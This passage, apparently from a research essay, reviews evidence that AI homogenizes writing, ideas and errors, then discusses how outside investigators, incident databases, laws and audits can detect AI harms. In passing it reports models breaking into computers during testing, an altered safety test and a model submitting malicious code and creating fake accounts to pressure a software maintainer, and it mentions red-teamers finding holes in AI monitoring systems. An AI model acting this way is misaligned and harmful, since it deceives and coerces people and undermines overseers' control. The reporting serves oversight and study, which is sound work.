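Both measures depend on what the researcher counts as an idea. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, then had another model label what each one compared time to. About 80% mentioned a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. But 132 of the answers listed several metaphors, and many of the rarer comparisons appeared only in those lists. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9. A person who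 wants a single metaphor and takes the first on the list may therefore see much less variety than they would expect from the higher figure.

### Similar answers within and across models

Schaeffer and colleagues were checking *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity among models. It took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and had each model answer each one 50 times. It tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

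Some of the overlap was word for word. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. More surprisingly, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the gap between those scores and 0.8 comes from the shared topic, because any two people who describe the same phone case will use some of the same words. They now say that the comparison only illustrates the scale and is not a matched baseline.

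Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request in one of the original tests. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity in the first study came from the answers sharing a subject.

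The stricter comparison may overcorrect slightly, because models also wrote the answers with different ideas that serve as its baseline. If all models share a style, that style makes the baseline answers more alike too. Only people's answers to the same requests could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

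Other studies compare models with people, and most find that people vary more. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by 10 models with stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompts, and found that the models' plots were consistently more alike. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same creativity tests, according to the psychology news site PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). A single chatbot did about as well as an average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found the same for product ideas and similar tasks in all five datasets it examined, though the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4.

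In a newer study, however, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*) had models propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent scientific papers. Models that answered directly converged on similar hypotheses, but the hypotheses of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as those of the papers' human authors. Repetition is therefore not inevitable in language models. But Thennal and Hatzel found that the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic story, so the difference may depend as much on the task as on the model.

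It is also unclear how much users can do about homogenization. It seems easier to get a model to vary its wording than its ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, telling a model to write as a poet known for startling images made its answers much more varied by embedding-based measures, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Thennal and Hatzel likewise found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, did little to vary their plots.

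All these studies describe what models write. They do not show whether anybody's own work or opinions changed as a result.

### Effects on people's own work

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the early experiment that did test this. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had had help.

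Stories by writers who could get up to five AI-generated ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (mainly how publishable they were) than unaided stories. Writers who had scored lower on a creativity word test beforehand gained most. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Each increase is roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which people acting in their own interest leave the group worse off.

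Access to AI ideas was randomly assigned, so the experiment shows that AI made the stories more alike. It does not show that AI help must have this effect, because every writer who got help drew on the same model with much the same instructions. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) extended the experiment by having AI take on ten different personas to produce 300 plots. Writers who got these plots produced stories as varied as those of people writing alone. A company could build such personas into its product without requiring users to do anything.

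The loss of variety also depends on when people start using AI. In an experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the loss came mainly from having AI supply the ideas. People who had their own ideas first and then used AI to work on them kept most of their collective variety.

Two reviews have estimated the average effect. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results from 1,017 participants and found that AI assistance reduced variety by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) analyzed 61 results from 19 studies and found a small effect. The newer estimate is probably the better guide because it draws on much more evidence.

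De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when they listed uses for an everyday object. According to Dolan, a few of the studies tested people again on new tasks after they had stopped using the AI, and their ideas were still more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, it would mean that AI had changed how people think and not only what they hand in.

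### Whose style people converge on

A loss of variety can affect some groups more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for leave. As they typed, 65 participants chosen at random saw suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept with one key.

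The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without the model's suggestions and 0.54 with them. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Descriptions of Diwali written with its help focused on sweets, gifts and family gatherings, whereas people writing without it were more likely to describe the worship. Indian writing also moved towards unaided American writing more than American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing, though both changes were small.

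Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy was 90.6% without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the emails alone, where people have little reason to mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, always guessing "India" would have been right 55% of the time. With suggestions, the classifier could therefore hardly tell the two countries' emails apart, although 65 emails are very few for such a test.

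Random assignment makes it likely that the suggestions caused these changes. But the statistical test of similarity treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the same 118 people wrote all the essays. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is therefore less certain than the published test implies, though it is still the best estimate.

The experiment also shows why a log of a model's suggestions is a poor substitute for the finished text. About half of the average Indian participant's essay came from the model, although participants accepted only 12.3% of its suggestions. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate might conclude that the model had little influence.

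### What public texts add

Published texts can fill some of the gaps in a developer's logs. They include work by people who use other companies' models or none at all, and some predate chatbots. They also show what writers kept after editing. Their great weakness is that they rarely show who used AI or for what.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared nonpublic personal statements from 372,793 college applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and some after. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. Raters still thought them more creative, apparently because of their wording. A study that measured only vocabulary would have found that variety was increasing.

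Comparing essays by date cannot show that ChatGPT caused this, because applicants may have had other reasons to write differently. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together, since the essays show a change on a large scale and the experiments show that AI can cause it.

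Without such experiments, a change in topics can easily look like a change in how people write. Suppose a website publishes equal numbers of articles about gardening and football. Two articles on the same subject have an average similarity of 0.6, and two on different subjects have 0.2, so the overall average is 0.4. If football grows to 80% of the articles, the average rises to 0.47, even though everyone writes as before.

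A change in who writes for the site can mislead researchers in the same way. If AI helps people with little English to publish for the first time, their articles may bring new ideas to the site and still make its style more uniform. If editors start using an AI tool to correct every submission, the articles will become more alike even if no author uses AI. If editors instead reject whatever sounds like a chatbot, researchers who look only at published articles will miss a change that did take place. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing articles on the same subject or following the same authors over time, but they can seldom see what an editor changed.

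### Has science narrowed?

The largest collections of public texts that researchers have studied in this way are scientific papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, since accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI. Samples of the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than samples of the other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests less exchange between the people working on a subject.

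Individual scientists seem to benefit from using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But more productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

Hao and colleagues conclude that AI "shrinks" the range of topics that science studies. Their measurement does not quite support that, because it compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science with and without AI. Under 1% of the papers used AI. Even if those papers cluster around a few topics, science as a whole would narrow only if AI work drew people or money away from other topics. Most of the AI papers also used older methods such as image recognition, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

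Hao and colleagues think that research that uses AI clusters where data is plentiful. If so, an AI tool that supplies missing data could spread research out. There is some evidence that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, did this. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Scientists had apparently avoided the first group because they knew too little about them. The paper did not find the same shift in early drug development.

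Bao and colleagues studied the literature as a whole, which tests more directly whether science has narrowed. Across 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, they found that the literature had become less varied. They also found that, after ChatGPT's release, more papers contained no statement that an expected effect was absent. Language models also rarely propose such negative hypotheses, so their influence is a plausible explanation. But funding and fashion also affect what scientists study, and a trend across the whole literature doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

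### Looking for lost variety in chat logs

Chat logs can also provide evidence of homogenization if researchers compare users with one another. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) did this to test the idea that beliefs spread through a feedback loop. Under this hypothesis, people tell a model what they think, and its developer trains the next version on what people write. That version repeats the common opinions, and people take them as independent confirmation of what they already believed.

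The study includes a mathematical model of this loop, with one AI and N − 1 users. Each user also gathers evidence of their own, and nobody realises that the AI's opinion already includes theirs. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. Every time confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, the loop multiplies it by

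(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the borrowed confidence fades and everyone eventually learns the truth. If it is above 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early mistakes are never corrected and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

That threshold is probably less alarming than it looks, even for a model with a billion users, because the weights are unlikely to stay the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a person trusts a friend's opinion more than one reply in a poll of millions. People can also check facts, and models can learn from sources other than users' opinions. The mathematics shows how a whole society could lock itself into an error, but not that any society is close to doing so.

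The team also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority, and the group converged on an extreme view on all four topics. This is weaker evidence than it seems because one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both the people and the authority, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

For real data, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's own messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured the typical distance between two random concepts. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

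The results were mixed. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, which fits the hypothesis better. Among the most active users, the switches were associated with less variety on all six measures the researchers tried, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

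Nobody knows why variety fell at those dates, as Qiu and colleagues admit. A new version might be better at certain tasks, for example, so people use it more for those and write about fewer other things. Messages are also an uncertain guide to beliefs, since someone who asks only about one election may have opinions on many other subjects. The study tried to detect narrowing in society but measured only variety in messages. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies could do better, because they can randomly vary what their chatbots do and follow the same users for longer.

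### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models can also make similar errors. This harm is related to homogenization but distinct from it, because shared errors matter even for questions with one right answer, where variety has no value of its own. The commodity forecasters had this problem when they all consulted the same model.

Agreement between models is not enough to show homogenization. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on about 81% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated, so researchers have to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites an earlier study that did this and found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. The paper's own results point in the same direction.

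Suppose five employers each use a model to screen job applications, and each model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all five employers reject only one good applicant in 100,000. Now suppose better models halve the error rate to 5%, but all make the same mistakes. Each employer now rejects fewer good applicants, but one good applicant in 20 cannot get an interview with any of the five.

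*The convergence paradox* calls this reliance by many decision-makers on a common signal "algorithmic monoculture" and stresses that its dangers are collective. Buying from different companies may not protect against them if the companies' models have learned from similar data. For the same reason, a patient who asks three chatbots about a symptom may be too reassured when they agree. If each chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000 when their errors are independent, but in one case in ten when their errors are fully shared.

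Anyone can look for shared errors without user data by giving several models the same questions with known answers. Finding the people affected by these errors is harder because, if the five employers use models from five companies, each company's logs contain only one ordinary rejection.

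## Who can gather the evidence that developers' logs lack

When five companies' models wrongly reject the same good applicant, only the applicant knows about all five rejections. To find the pattern, anyone else would need records from all five companies and a reason to compare them. The organizations that might do this differ in what they can see and what they must look for.

### Investigators inside the company

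Outsiders can study what a model did during a company's internal work only if the company gives them access. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate four break-ins by its models. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed, with a promise that METR would have as much time as it thought necessary.

METR could also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. An investigator who saw only the seven known runs could explain them but could not tell whether there were others. Anthropic's employees could also share confidential information, so METR could ask about decisions that weren't recorded in the transcripts, such as why the company dropped certain exercises from a model's training.

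The eight weeks, counted from the announcement, ended on November 4, and METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. Up to November 5, its *Updates* listed no report on the four incidents. On December 5, its front page featured its inquiry into OpenAI's agents but nothing on Anthropic's break-ins. For now, the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of the break-ins.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, it can require removals only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data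 and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August risk report under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, METR has no legal right to be there and depends on an invitation.

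Access also helps the public less if investigators can't share what they saw. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence. But METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

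In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra, who helped investigate OpenAI's agents, points out that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have just taught their models to do well on those tests. Auditors can't verify a claim if nobody knows what evidence would confirm it.

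The objection is strong for overall judgements of risk, but many useful questions are simpler. An outsider can check whether a company searched all the relevant transcripts, which Anthropic at first had not done, or attack a monitor and see what gets through. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same to part of Anthropic's monitoring and security in March. Outside testers can also try kinds of sabotage that the company's own staff had not thought of.

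Investigators who depend on a company's invitation may hesitate to offend it. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but METR has received access and tokens (in effect, free use of models) from several AI companies. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably keep operating without a company's goodwill, but the access would be harder to replace. Every outside team with confidential data is also another target for thieves. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

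A government body that runs its own tests has its own transcripts and needs less permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated what Mythos 5 did during the institute's July test. In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic analysed the incident separately, so readers can compare two accounts. But the institute had designed the test, so it was partly investigating its own failure. Its records also don't cover how Anthropic's staff or customers use the model.

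All these inquiries concern what models do. METR's team inside Anthropic works on alignment risk much as the company's own staff do, and its role doesn't require it to find out whether students are losing skills.

The pilot in which three outside groups studied Claude conversations came closer to such questions because the researchers chose their own questions. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules. It altered or removed under 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers why. The Oxford group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Warmth might cheer people up, or Claude might be warmer to cheerful people, and the group ran no experiment to distinguish these explanations. The pilot was also slow and expensive, and Anthropic has not decided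 how far it can expand the programme.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases don't need a company's permission, because they mostly draw on news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report. Volunteer editors review the reports and group those about the same event. By January 2025 it held 869 incidents from 4,406 reports.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares these incidents with the risks that researchers and developers write about. For the developers' view, it uses 461,181 model cards, which are documents describing models, from Hugging Face as of July 2024. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 83% of those sections were the unchanged default template.

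| Source | What one entry is | Entries | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | A risk that a developer described | 2,863 | Technical limits, safety and bias |
| MIT Risk Repository | A risk from a published framework | 967 | Governance, effects on society and threats to human agency |
| AI Incident Database | An event in which AI caused harm or failed | 869 | Malicious use and misinformation |

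The subjects researchers favour together account for under 15% of recorded incidents, while those developers favour account for over half. A database of events would contain few cases of lost agency even if such cases were common, so this comparison can't show that researchers worry too much about them and too little about things that go wrong every week.

A harm normally enters the database only if it has a date, an AI system that somebody can name, and a victim or witness who tells a reporter. The harm to the student who got 200 homework solutions has none of these. The student lost the ability to solve problems gradually, and the teacher who notices in June may blame the pandemic, the textbook or the student.

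Suppose 10,000 people become seriously dependent on chatbots and one case in 1,000 reaches the news, perhaps through a lawsuit. The database would then have ten entries for dependence. If AI agents also delete the records of 100 companies and half of those cases reach the news, it would have 50 entries for deleted records. Dependence would have 100 times as many cases but a fifth as many entries, so anyone who set priorities by counting entries would put deleted records first.

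A gradual harm that enters a database does so through its most dramatic moment. Allan Brooks's month of false beliefs became a news story because he realised what had happened and spoke about it. If someone gradually comes out of a similar delusion and tells nobody, the database will have no record of it.

The categories are uncertain too. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the incidents, and in a test on the MIT repository it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Many of its apparent errors involved malicious use and misinformation, the categories that stand out among the incidents, although the researchers think some of those cases fit more than one category. The model cards also come from a narrow sample of developers, since anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and many authors copy text from other cards.

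Even for sudden events, a database can be no more reliable than the news reports it draws on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an incident monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify articles. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers three break-ins between April and July 2026 and attributes them to misconfigured tests, so it omits the January incident and the misalignment that Anthropic later described. It also lists the AI system's task as "Event/anomaly detection", although the models' task was to break into computers. The entry still helps researchers find the articles, but anyone who counted such entries by cause would misclassify this one.

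### Asking users and counting their tools

Surveys can reach people who use several companies' models, people who have stopped using them and people who never started. No single developer's logs cover all these groups. A survey can also ask what happened after a chat ended. But respondents can report only what they have noticed. Someone who no longer checks a chatbot's advice won't know how much of it was wrong, and a student who has never tried to work without help may sincerely report no loss of skill.

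Donated chat histories can fill some of the gaps in developers' logs. If a person exports a year of conversations from three companies, a researcher can see their use across all three, which none of the companies can. If the same person also takes a test without AI, the researcher can compare that use with the test result. The comparison could suggest which habits are worth testing in a controlled trial, though it isn't one itself.

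People who donate their conversations may not be representative of all users. Suppose 10% of users are dependent on a chatbot, and they are half as likely as others to donate their conversations because they find them embarrassing. Only 5.3% of donors would then be dependent. Researchers can adjust for observable differences such as age or education, but here the reluctance to donate comes from the dependence they want to measure. People may also delete their worst conversations before donating the rest.

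Researchers can study agents through their tools, the small programs that let a model send an email, edit a file or make a payment. Developers publish many of these tools openly, and one study examined 177,000 of them. Because different models can use the same tool, this approach can reveal a trend towards riskier uses across the industry, including among people who run models on their own computers and send no logs to anybody.

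A published tool shows what an agent could do, but seldom what it did. The office manager's agent could have used the same file-deletion tool to remove old logs or the payroll backup. Companies also have reason to keep private the tools that connect to their own payroll and customer records, so a public collection probably leaves out some of the most consequential ones. Tool counts could help an investigator decide which industries to examine first, but finding evidence of misconduct would still require the transcripts.

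### What the law requires companies to look for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The altered safety test described in the discussion of sabotage could count as loss of control.

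Signatories also have to consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. Dependence could qualify, but the company makes the first assessment. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and the text leaves room to argue either way about loss of skill. A company could argue that it isn't specific to them, since even GPT-4 was enough to lower students' exam scores. Regulators could reply that better models give people more reason to skip practice.

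The Code also requires monitoring after release. Its suggested methods include collecting user feedback and talking to affected groups. These would help find harms that people notice, but probably not the disempowering conversations that Claude.ai users rated above average. The suggested methods also don't necessarily include a control group.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with internal deployment. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders can't easily check them.

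The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most aggregate harm because it requires a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ten million savers who each lose $10 a year to unnecessary fund fees would together lose $1 billion in ten years, but no single incident would cost any of them more than a few dollars. The lost payroll backup doesn't qualify either, because the damage is far too small.

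Companies also add their own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", which means people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or nobody can feasibly undo it. A slow, reversible harm does not meet this last criterion, however many people it affects.

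The criterion is sensible in that the framework helps OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and a company can correct a slow, reversible harm afterwards. But it can do so only if somebody is measuring the harm by then. A slow harm can also become irreversible. A doctor who has lost the habit of finding growths unaided can practise again, but once a hospital's last experienced doctors have retired, it may have nobody left to teach the skill. In principle, OpenAI could include such a risk in the framework by considering its final stage, though it would have to show that the risk was measurable while the losses were still small.

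OpenAI can still study a harm that fails these criteria, and it has published estimates of emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It did so voluntarily, and it also decides how often to repeat the estimates and whether to report their error rates.

### Who should measure a harm that no company causes alone

Independent audits could make such choices less voluntary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors with deep access examine each leading AI company. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. They would also cover internal deployment, which audits limited to released products would miss.

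The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company gives them. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as the next goal for the most advanced developers, and say that the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

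Auditing a company works fairly well for studying addiction, because an auditor can examine how that company's product affects its users. It works badly for homogenization and shared errors, because the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If the company has never claimed anything about the variety of people's ideas, and no law or standard mentions it, the auditor has little to check the company against.

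There is a good case for leaving such effects out of company audits. No single developer causes them or can measure them from its own records. A company that made its model's answers more varied might lose customers to competitors and hardly change the overall effect. Auditors also have enough to do already, since they can't yet rule out that a company is deceiving them about its security. A vague duty to assess effects on society might produce long reports with no findings anyone could act on.

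No company can measure the effect alone, but that is also the best argument for making companies share data. Suppose two developers each serve half of all people who want a name for a café, and each model draws from ten equally likely names. Within either company, two customers get the same name 10% of the time. If both models use the same ten names, the figure for all customers is also 10%. If the two lists have no name in common, it is 5%, because customers of different companies never match. Each company would measure 10% in both cases, although twice as many names are in use in the second.

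Neither company would have to hand over conversations to settle this. If aᵢ is the share of the first company's customers who got name *i*, and bᵢ is the share of the second company's, the chance that one customer from each company will match is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ.

A table of counts from each company is enough. The companies could leave out very rare answers, which add little to the total and might identify someone. An outsider could get rough counts without the companies' help by sending both models the same request many times, but would have to guess how real customers phrase their requests and how often they ask for a second suggestion.

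Supplying data also doesn't mean accepting blame. Shops report their prices to national statistical offices, and nobody holds any one shop responsible for inflation. If AI companies had a similar duty, somebody would have to decide in advance what to count, which would be hard to get right. A regulator who asked for counts of café names would learn nothing about medical advice. Asking for everything would be worse, because it would create a huge store of private information and probably reveal companies' business to their competitors.

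Even a well-designed duty would fill only some of the gaps, because pooled counts describe only the models' answers. The missing facts about the student are in schools, and those about doctors are in hospitals. The Polish centres found their fall in detection from their own examination records, without any usage logs from the AI tool's maker. A school could watch for a decline in the same way by giving its pupils the same kind of supervised test every year. To find out whether AI had caused a decline, the school would need a comparison group, set up before nearly all its pupils were using AI.
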